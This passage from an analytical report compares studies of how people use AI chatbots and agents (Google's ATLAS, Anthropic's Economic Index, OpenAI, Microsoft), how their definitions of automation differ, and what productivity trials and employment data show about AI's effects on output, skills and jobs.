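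Iscenko and colleagues consider a more hopeful possibility, in which well-paid professionals automate their own routine tasks and collaborate with AI on the rest, making their skills more valuable. They say only that this may be happening, and warn that it could increase wage inequality. Google cannot confirm this with ATLAS because it cannot link a person's routine requests to their non-routine ones. Some of the routine requests probably come from analysts and managers automating their own work, but others may come from people who would once have sent that work to a clerk.

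## How other companies' records compare

Anthropic has studied its users' conversations since early 2025 and classifies nearly half of them as automation, several times the share in Google's data. The companies define automation differently, and that alone could produce most of the gap, though people may also delegate far more to Claude than to Gemini.

### The usage studies

Handa and colleagues wrote the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. They analyzed conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's chat product, and excluded all business and API customers. They classified 57% of use as augmentation, which is roughly what Google calls collaborative use, and 43% as automation. Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis in *Economic primitives* with data from November 2025 and found 52% augmentation and 45%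 automation on Claude.ai. TechInformed reported that 75% of records among API customers counted as automation.

Two more editions appeared in 2026. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a week of data from February, when augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land. The newest edition, from June (Anthropic, 2026), mainly covers what Claude produces and how much autonomy it has, and the main text gives no new overall split between augmentation and automation. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the series still showed June 26 as its last update.

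OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), sorted messages from consumer accounts by what the user wanted and had no category called automation. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means wanting output such as an email or code, and "expressing" covers the rest. Doing made up 40% of all messages and about 56% of work-related messages. Later studies of ChatGPT records, such as Chin and Richmond's, have focused more on whose job a message concerns.

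Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025) matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to work activities, separating the user's goal from what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user wants to operate office equipment, while the AI is teaching someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's had nothing in common. News headlines nevertheless presented the results as a warning about jobs. Digital Watch's *Research shows AI complements, not replaces, human work* criticized those headlines for confusing overlap with replacement.

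| Study | Product and dates | Unit | What counts as automation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iscenko and colleagues | Gemini app, AI Mode and free API use, April 2026 | Cluster of interactions | Asking AI for a whole task, or a major part of it, from start to finish | Under 10% in non-routine cognitive work, over 25% in routine cognitive work |
| Handa and colleagues | Claude.ai, December 2024 to January 2025 | Conversation | Claude fulfills the request with minimal human involvement | 43% |
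| Anthropic, January 2026 edition | Claude.ai, November 2025 | Conversation | Little or no input from the user after the request | 45% |
| The same edition | Claude API, November 2025 | API record | The same | 75% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 edition | Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversation | The same | About 44%, if 3% again fit neither category |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT consumer accounts, May 2024 to June 2025 | Message | No such category; "doing" is the nearest | "Doing" is 40% of all messages and 56% of work messages |
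| Tomlinson and colleagues | Microsoft Copilot, January to September 2024 | Conversation | No such category; the AI's activity is separate from the user's goal | No overlap between the two in 40% of conversations |

Google and Anthropic agree much better on how many occupations use AI for a large share of their tasks. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic found AI use in at least half of the tasks in 11% of occupations, and in at least three-quarters of the tasks in 4%. Google's figures are 11% and 3%. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic required only five users and 15 conversations to count a task, and had a much smaller sample. Anthropic later raised its figure for occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks from 36% to 49%. Axios reported this as growth, but the 49% counts every task found in any edition, so the figure cannot fall as editions are added.

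### The study that shared Google's headline

PYMNTS based its headline about companies using AI for "collaboration not automation" on two studies released on July 23, 2026. The second was *On the threshold*, a white paper that the Swiss staffing company Adecco commissioned and produced with the advisory firm Altermind. *On the threshold* draws on academic research, institutional data and the history of earlier technologies, according to Adecco Group's announcement, *AI is redesigning work* (2026). Because it isn't a usage study, it can't confirm Google's finding about what people ask AI to do.

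Adecco argues that AI is changing tasks faster than it eliminates jobs, and that the real risk is that employers won't redesign work quickly enough. The company sells help with redesigning work. According to the summary of its announcement, 18% of US firms have built AI into their core workflows at scale, but the figure further down is fewer than one in ten. PYMNTS used the lower figure.

### One email under three definitions

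Anthropic sorts conversations into five types by how the user and Claude work together. Two count as automation: "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and "feedback loops", in which the user responds to the result and Claude tries again. The other three count as augmentation: working on a task together over several rounds, having Claude check something, and learning.

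Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who writes "edit this email" and then asks for a more casual tone. Anthropic classifies this as automation. Google would probably label it as review and refinement, which it counts as collaborative, because the user wrote the email and AI only changed it. OpenAI would classify it as "doing".

| Anthropic's type | Example | Likely label in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
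| Directive (automation) | "Translate this document" | Task automation if the listed task is translating; partial drafting if the translation is one piece of a larger task |
| Feedback loop (automation) | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" | Review and refinement |
| Task iteration (augmentation) | Builds a report with Claude over many messages | Partial drafting, ideation or task automation, depending on how much of the report the user wants |
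| Validation (augmentation) | Asks whether a report's text matches its totals | Review and refinement |
| Learning (augmentation) | Asks how a spreadsheet formula works | Information retrieval and learning |

The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose a shop owner asks for a finished article on garden furniture, then sends a dozen more messages to change the tone and swap products. Anthropic would probably classify this as task iteration because the owner stayed involved throughout, while Google could classify it as task automation because the owner wanted AI to write the whole article.

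Anthropic's labels describe how much the user takes part in the conversation, while Google's describe how much of the job the user wants the AI to do. An employer might care about either, because workers save time by taking less part in the conversation, but they save a lot of time only if the AI does a large part of the job.

A rough calculation shows how much the definitions matter. In November 2025, 45% of Claude.ai conversations counted as automation, with 32% classed as directive and 13% as feedback loops. If Google's system labeled all the feedback loops as review or drafting, and only a third of the directive conversations covered a whole O*NET task, Claude's automation share would drop to about 11%, close to the probable overall share for Gemini, without any change in what people did. The one-third is a guess, since nobody has published a comparison that applies both sets of labels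 to the same conversations.

Iscenko and colleagues mention the difference in a footnote and point out that augmentation "still represents the majority" in Anthropic's data. That majority is 52%, which is much less reassuring than the "vast majority" in their own summary. In Google's data, a cluster can also hide a minority of users who want AI to do the whole task. Anthropic avoids this by labeling each conversation separately.

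### Different customers, different channels

Claude's users are an unusual group. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of API traffic, though these occupations account for 4% of US employment. Code is easier to hand over to AI than a marketing plan is, because the user can run the code and see whether it works.

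The comparison is also uneven because Google applied its intent labels only to work, while Anthropic's split covers every Claude.ai conversation. Personal use made up 35% of those conversations in November and coursework 19%, so less than half were for work. A student who pastes in an assignment and asks for the answers adds to Anthropic's automation share but would not count toward Google's.

The largest difference is between chat and API use. When Anthropic first examined business use of its API in September 2025, 77% of that use counted as automation, compared with about 50% in the chat product. One would expect this when a program sends the request and no person is there to discuss the answer. Unlike the free users in Google's API sample, Anthropic's customers include businesses that pay to build Claude into their operations.

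Some of the API use that Anthropic recorded was for the routine office tasks in which Google found the most automation. Office and administrative support rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of API records, and Anthropic took this as a sign that businesses were automating email management, document processing and scheduling. Sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share of API use in the three months to February 2026, as did monitoring markets and proposing trades.

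### How the automation share has moved

Iscenko and Strand call ATLAS v1.0 the start of a long-term project, but no second version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Anthropic's series is therefore the best available guide to how much such a number can change.

| Claude.ai data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
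| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 53% | About 44% | – |

(The August totals follow from the changes that Anthropic reported in November. The January figures differ slightly from the first edition's 57% and 43%, which add up to 100% and so leave no room for conversations that fit neither category.)

Directive conversations rose by 12 percentage points in the seven months between the first two rows, which suggested a rapid shift toward delegation. They then fell by seven points over the next three months. The sample of about a million conversations is too large for chance to explain a change of that size. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still judged that the underlying trend was toward automation, and that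 the August figure had made it look faster than it was.

The February figure slightly weakens that reading, though three months is too short to be conclusive. The size of the swings matters more for Google's study than their direction. The directive share changed by seven points in one quarter, which is most of the "less than 10%" that Google reported for non-routine cognitive work. A second ATLAS sample from another season could look noticeably different even if nothing important had changed. For example, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May.

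In Anthropic's February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work back and forth with Claude and much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction, although Anthropic had also supposed that people would automate more as they gained experience. Their conversations were also more successful by Claude's own assessment, with a difference of about three percentage points among people doing the same kind of task. Perhaps users learn that collaboration gets better results, or experienced users who wanted to delegate may have left the chat product for tools better suited to it.

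### When delegation leaves the chat window

Anthropic has two such tools, Claude Code for programming and Cowork for office work. Both let Claude work as an agent, carrying out a job in many steps without a person directing each one. In the June edition, Anthropic wrote that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people use AI.

Anthropic used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how much Claude decided for itself in each product. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work, and the rest came from a different mix of work. For blog posts, the clearest case, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. A gap remained when both products ran the same model, so the product itself, and not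 just what the AI can do, seems to influence how much people delegate.

The automation share in chat can fall even as total delegation rises, because users may move delegated work to another product. Suppose 45 of 100 chat conversations are automated, and the users behind 15 of these switch to an agent. The chat product then has 30 automated conversations out of 85, or 35%, down ten points, though people are delegating as much as before. Something similar has probably happened with programming. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API.

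Automation in the API nonetheless "decreased sharply" by February 2026. PPC Land plausibly attributed this to how Anthropic classifies the records. Claude Code splits programming work into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. A call that corrects one error in response to a test may look like collaboration, even if the other party is a program. The automation measure could therefore have fallen because more of the work was running by itself. Google's API records have the same weakness.

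### Agents inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which uses agents heavily, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

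AI's share of the work at one company in nearly the same month could be 90% or 26%, depending on what one counts, because writing the code is only one part of developing AI. Someone also has to decide what to build, which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person to respond.

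An employee with several agents waiting is still deeply involved in the work, so it can still be called "collaboration", but the arrangement is very different from a mechanic asking Gemini about an error code. During the same period, Anthropic hired for a smaller share of junior technical positions, which suggests that the people using the agents may not be the ones who lose opportunities.

Anthropic is a poor model for the average employer. Its staff build the product, and much of their output is code, which AI agents do best. Its own economists suggest only that it "could be a leading indicator" for other companies. A hospital or a building firm has less work that an agent can finish on a computer, and more reason to worry about mistakes.

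### What AI could do by late 2026

Usage records show what people ask for, so they can lag behind AI's abilities when those grow quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

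The research group METR measures an AI model's ability by its "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year and would have roughly quadrupled between Google's April sample and METR's report in late November.

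METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear answers, and the freelance projects come with a complete brief, but many jobs have neither. At success rates of 41% or 50%, at least half of attempts fail and someone has to catch the failures, so high scores don't by themselves make delegation worthwhile.

Higher success rates can make AI worth trying quite suddenly. For example, a project might take a person ten hours, while an AI result takes one hour to check and is useless if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first saves an average of 15 minutes of work but adds an hour of checking, so it wastes 45 minutes. At 41.3%, it saves a little over three hours after checking. The break-even point is 10%. A manager who tried this in 2025 and gave up was probably right, but the same decision a year later would waste a good deal of time. Nobody could have predicted the change from the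 earlier usage records.

### Slow organizations or missing records

The automation share on Claude.ai stayed between 41% and 49% in every measurement up to February 2026, even though AI can do much more. One explanation is that organizations change slowly. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study, draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said that the most valuable uses often required reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Giving an employee a chatbot takes an afternoon, but changing who approves an insurance claim may require new software, training and the consent of several departments. Even at Anthropic, where few people need to be persuaded to use AI, agents spend much of their time waiting for humans.

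If this explanation is right, low automation in 2026 is a poor guide to automation in 2028. AI can already do more than companies use it for, and its use will grow as they finish reorganizing. But that growth might stop well short of what AI can do if people are still needed to check the work and take responsibility for it.

The other explanation is that delegation has grown quickly in places that chat records don't cover. The evidence for this is more direct, at least for programming and some routine office work. Automation made up about three-quarters of Anthropic's API use in both August and November 2025, compared with about half of chat use. For the same kinds of work, people also delegated more in Claude Code than in chat. ATLAS lacks equivalent records for paid API use and Google's coding agent.

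Both explanations can be true in different parts of the economy. In software, the work seems to have moved out of the chat window before usage studies could measure the change. Outside software, there is less evidence of a hidden boom in delegation than of companies still working out how to reorganize. Records from Gemini Enterprise could help show which explanation fits which jobs. If automation shares in accounting or human resources were low even in those records, companies' slowness to reorganize would be the better explanation for those jobs.

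## What faster work does to output and to the number of jobs

Researchers can't tell from ATLAS whether a conversation saved a mechanic an hour or wasted one. To find out, they have to compare what people produce with and without AI. They have done this most thoroughly in software, because programmers' tools record almost every step.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured progress in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. It put no limit on the use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

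Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimate that AI had raised output by about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came when developers first adopted the tools, and the rest built up as they used them more.

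The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. A developer with a lot to do may use more AI as a result, which would make AI look more effective than it is. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically reliable. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time, because they attribute much of the rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

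An engineer could also meet such a target by splitting one change into two. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change didn't rise, but this is a crude test of quality because some faults take months to be found.

The extra code made more work for the people who review it. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company relied on AI reviewers to keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

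He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies are as keen on AI or provide it as freely as the one they studied. Even there, the gain in code repositories from before 2022 was about 12%, small enough to be due to chance.

### Much more code, a little more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI from lines of code to releases, the published versions of a program that customers can use. They had data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, including when each began using three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to reduce the chance that people using AI privately would distort the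 comparison.

| What the researchers counted | Level with all three kinds of tool (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-quoted 180% increase in coding activity counts commits, while releases rose by 30%, so an employer who counted commits would report a gain six times as large as one who counted releases, for the same developers and tools.

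Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that still depend on people, who have to review the code and decide whether to publish it. AI has sped up those steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simple version of such a model, where the two count equally, doubling the amount of code raises final output by 21% if people put in the same effort as before. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is about the most that additional code can achieve.

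People don't seem to be using more software as a result. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and less on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four marketplaces in the study, and more new apps had hardly any users. The additional apps may not be very good, or people may need more time to find them. These figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as a tool that saves forty clerks an hour a day.

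### Trials outside programming

Two experiments from 2023 shaped early expectations, though both tested models far weaker than those of 2026. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of 453 professionals and found that it cut the time for a writing task by 40%. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents found that AI raised productivity by 34% for novices and very little for the most experienced.

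In one of the largest recent trials, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for trial courts, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges who had both JudgeGPT and the specific training were more likely to adopt the assistant.

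According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the AI assistant returned $38.50 for every dollar invested, though that figure must depend heavily on the value assigned to a settled case. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a large language model before. The trial is a better guide to what happens when an institution introduces AI with proper training than when it only buys subscriptions.

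### Better drafts, but not always better lawyers

Google ran its own trial with patent lawyers to test whether people who work with AI also get better at their job. Six Google employees wrote the paper with David Autor, who also reviewed ATLAS. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary by Park (2026), describes the design in detail. The team recruited 133 lawyers at 11 US firms that draft patents for Google and randomly chose 90 to use InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool, for three months. The other 43 worked without AI writing tools.

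After about 10 days and again after about 90, each lawyer drafted part of a patent application for a fictional invention, and those with InFlow could use it. At the end, everyone also had to correct an error-filled draft without AI. Attorneys from another firm graded the results without knowing who had used the tool.

Lawyers with AI wrote drafts that scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Google equates the first figure with a rise of about ten percentile points, such as from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved their drafts more than senior ones did.

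When everyone worked without AI, senior lawyers who had used InFlow scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, they had more strong scores and more low ones. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

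The evidence for the second half of that phrase is thin. Only 24 junior lawyers completed the task without AI, and seven of them came from the comparison group. The margin of error is therefore roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could have learned as much as the seniors without the trial detecting it. Google also paid for the study and supplied the tool. But a simpler success story would have served Google better, which makes the mixed result somewhat more believable.

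Other experiments suggest that learning depends on how people use AI. In a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, some used Gemini from the start of an assignment and others only to edit the finished text, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Those who used it from the start did better later, even without it, one of the researchers said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* In an experiment by Reyes, students wrote better essays a week after using AI, and those who had asked it to explain ideas improved more. Those who had asked it to generate text lost their early gains once they had to write alone.

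Experienced people can lose skills too. Scientific American reported on Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had an AI detection tool, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Once they were used to the tool, they found growths in significantly fewer examinations when it was unavailable.

### How many workers a faster firm needs

When work reliably gets faster, the number of people an employer needs also depends on whether customers buy more as prices fall. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

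If AI makes each of a translation agency's ten translators 20% more productive, each page takes a sixth less labor. If the agency then lowers its price by a sixth and the elasticity of demand is *e*, sales grow to 1.2ᵉ times their old level. Since each translator now produces 1.2 times as much, the agency needs 10 × 1.2ᵉ ÷ 1.2 translators.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Translators needed |
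|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10% | About 9 |
| 1 | +20% | 10 |
| 2 | +44% | 12 |

The translators could have exactly the same conversations with Gemini in all three cases.

The result also depends on how far the price falls. If the agency kept its old price and sold no more than before, it would need only 8.3 translators. If wages made up just half of its costs and it passed on the saving, the price would fall by a twelfth, and it would need 9.9 translators even with an elasticity of 2. An agency that cuts its prices before its rivals may also take customers from them, so its two new jobs may come partly at the expense of translators elsewhere. Once every agency has the same tools, total employment depends on how much more translation people want at the lower price.

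Demand for some kinds of work is far from met. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending court cases at the end of 2024 and fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, so a judge who works faster still has plenty to do. The evidence from app stores is less encouraging, because developers supplied more apps but people didn't use apps more.

At the software company, total pull requests tripled while pull requests per developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Managers who had written little code before were contributing more, and the company may have been growing anyway, so the increase doesn't show that AI created jobs there. But the company didn't cut its number of developers in half when each one's output doubled.

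### Tasks lost and tasks gained

In the translation example, people keep the same tasks and do them faster. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study what happens when machines take over some tasks completely, and they distinguish three effects. The displacement effect is the loss of work for the people who did those tasks. The productivity effect increases demand for workers, because lower costs lead to more sales, which require more people in the remaining tasks, and customers can spend what they save on other things. The new-task effect comes from new kinds of work that people do better than machines.

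Their theory implies that mediocre automation can be worse for workers than very good automation. If AI does a clerk's work for 2% less than the clerk costs, the clerk loses the work, but prices barely fall and hardly any new demand follows. If AI does it for 90% less, the clerk loses the same work, but the savings can pay for a good deal of other work.

Checking AI-written code is one example of a new task, or at least an old one that has grown. People may not keep such tasks for long, since AI was reviewing 84% of the software company's pull requests by the end of the study. New tasks are hard to find in ATLAS because Google's system matches every request to a task already on the O*NET list. They also don't necessarily go to the people who need them. Autor told Lichtenberg that workers who lose old careers generally can't take up the new roles.

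### Why it matters which tasks disappear

Two jobs can lose the same number of tasks to machines and fare very differently. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the difference depends on whether the lost tasks were the simple or the difficult part of the job.

They assume that people who can do a difficult task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse. They also assume that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't do, because many tasks are hard to separate from the rest. For example, professionals sort their own travel receipts because only the traveler knows what each expense was for.

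If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is more demanding on average. Fewer people are qualified for it, so pay rises and employment falls. If the machine takes over the difficult tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay falls.

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Afterward, the accounting clerks mostly solved problems that require training, while the inventory clerks mostly counted, stocked and weighed goods.

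| Occupation in the US | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations that cover the US civilian workforce. This is stronger evidence than the two occupations alone, since the growth of large warehouses would also have created jobs for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson also found that the number of tasks has a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, though their pay didn't fall.

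The two economists acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern. Their model assumes that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output is above one. If it is below one, accounting clerks could have lost jobs because each got more done and employers didn't need that much more accounting, as with the nine translators. A shortage of qualified people would then have had little to do with it.

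### Measuring expertise by counting words

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson used the words in the official descriptions of thousands of tasks to infer how much expertise each task requires. Specialists use rare words when common ones aren't precise enough, so a word indicates expertise if it is uncommon and appears mostly in one field. "Amortize," for example, is rare and almost always concerns finance.

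A 1995 word-frequency guide for educators gives higher scores to words that are common and appear in many fields. A task's expertise is 100 minus the average score of the words in its description. The method ignores what the description means, yet it predicts fairly well which occupations pay more.

Iscenko and colleagues scored the nearly 19,000 O*NET tasks for expertise and sorted them into four equal groups. Within each group, they compared the mix of tasks people bring to Gemini with the mix in O*NET. Gemini use was most over-represented in cognitive tasks with the lowest expertise scores, especially non-routine ones. Their examples are rewriting material such as news reports in another language and writing product specifications for goods a company wants to buy.

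If AI is taking over the simplest parts of jobs, the theory predicts higher pay and fewer positions in those jobs. Iscenko and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, writing that more research is needed to explain the pattern and its consequences. They mention that today's models may be most useful for simple tasks, in which case use may spread to expert tasks as models improve. The prediction could then reverse, with lower pay and easier entry.

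There are two more reasons for caution. The theory concerns tasks that people no longer do, whereas Google labeled most Gemini use as collaborative. It also depends on whether a task is simple compared with the other tasks in the same job, but ATLAS compares each task with tasks across the whole economy. Translating a news report gets a low score because the task's description uses ordinary words, but it is the core of a translator's work and few people can do it well. If AI takes over that task, the theory predicts lower pay for translators, not higher.

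Another problem is that the calculation compares tasks only within each expertise group. Suppose non-routine cognitive tasks make up 20% of the tasks in the low-expertise group and 60% of its Gemini use, so they are over-represented by a factor of three. In the high-expertise group, they make up 50% of the tasks and 90% of the use, a factor of 1.8. The low-expertise factor is higher even if people use Gemini four times as often for high-expertise tasks overall. According to the paper's summary, tasks that require low to middling expertise see relatively more use than the most expert ones. That may be true, but this calculation alone can't establish it.

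### Catching up or pulling ahead

Iscenko and colleagues describe two ways AI could change inequality between workers. In the first, AI becomes cheap and easy for everyone to use, employers train their staff, and less skilled workers catch up. Evidence for this comes mostly from experiments in which researchers or employers provide the AI. Novices in customer support gained the most, as did junior lawyers drafting patents. Less experienced developers also benefited more when three technology companies introduced a coding assistant, according to MIT Sloan.

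In the second, workers who already have an advantage pull further ahead. The pay figures in ATLAS suggest that they use AI more, and they may also use it better because they know which tasks suit it and can spot its mistakes. Employers might then keep their senior staff and hire fewer beginners. The best evidence is a programming study published in *Science*, which Complexity Science Hub summarized in *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. It found that less experienced programmers use AI most but that the productivity gains go to experienced ones.

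Iscenko and colleagues attribute the conflict between these findings mainly to differences in adoption. Experiments give everyone in a group the same access, while in ordinary life people and companies choose whether to use AI. Adoption can't be the whole explanation, because the less experienced programmers in the *Science* study were already using AI more than their seniors. Google's own patent trial assigned the tool at random, and the seniors still appeared to learn more, so equal access may not be enough for less experienced workers to gain as much.

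The software company fits neither scenario well. There, He and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers, though managers gained the most.

Autor and Thompson's theory implies that if a beginner with AI can produce what only an expert could before, more people will enter the occupation and its pay will fall. Pay would become more equal partly because experts would earn less.

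Automating simple work could also leave fewer experts in the next generation. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners do simple work early in their careers and pick up practical knowledge that is hard to write down. In the model, a company that automates this work benefits immediately, while much of the loss falls years later on workers and other employers. Companies therefore automate more of it than is best for society.

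## What employment and hiring records show

If companies are already automating beginners' work, as in Ide's model, many of the people affected will be people who weren't hired. They don't appear in ATLAS or in counts of layoffs. Economists have looked for them in payrolls, government registers, job ads and unemployment claims. Most find little effect on overall employment. Several find that young people have more trouble getting into the occupations where AI is most useful, but they disagree about whether AI is the reason.

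### Employment as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, the share of American workers in each occupation. If AI were eliminating many bookkeeping jobs, bookkeepers would become a smaller share of the workforce. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reported that the mix had changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the early years of computers and the internet. But the faster change began before ChatGPT, and the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly moved. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

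The researchers compare their method to an alarm that would detect a house fire but might miss a small fire on the stove. The method would also miss an occupation that stopped hiring beginners but kept its older staff for longer, because the occupation's share of the workforce could stay the same.

Unemployment has risen in the jobs most exposed to AI, but no faster than in other jobs. SIEPR calculated from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, that the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. This looks like a general weakening of the job market. However, unemployment statistics group people by their last job, so both groups leave out graduates who are still looking for their first.

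Danish researchers can follow individuals more closely because they can link survey answers to official records of each person's work and pay. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, and found that AI had changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of data, in which nearly everyone whose workplace supported chatbots used them, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users differed in pay, but they had done so before ChatGPT existed.

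Comparisons between people or firms that use AI and those that don't can miss effects that affect both groups, such as job cuts at firms that lose customers to a rival that uses AI. An employer may also stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people later. Still, large losses among the Danish chatbot users themselves would have been hard to miss.

In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of American firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Employment at firms that bought AI services grew by 10% in the following two years, mainly at the firms that spent the most per employee. AI may not have caused that growth, since growing firms have more money to spend on software.

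Job ads show a similar pattern. Economists at the Federal Reserve found in March 2026 that firms that adopted AI had not reduced their postings. Ads for software developers, among the workers most exposed to AI, grew faster than other ads over the year to July. But ads are an imperfect measure of hiring, because AI makes them easier to write and there is some evidence that employers now post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

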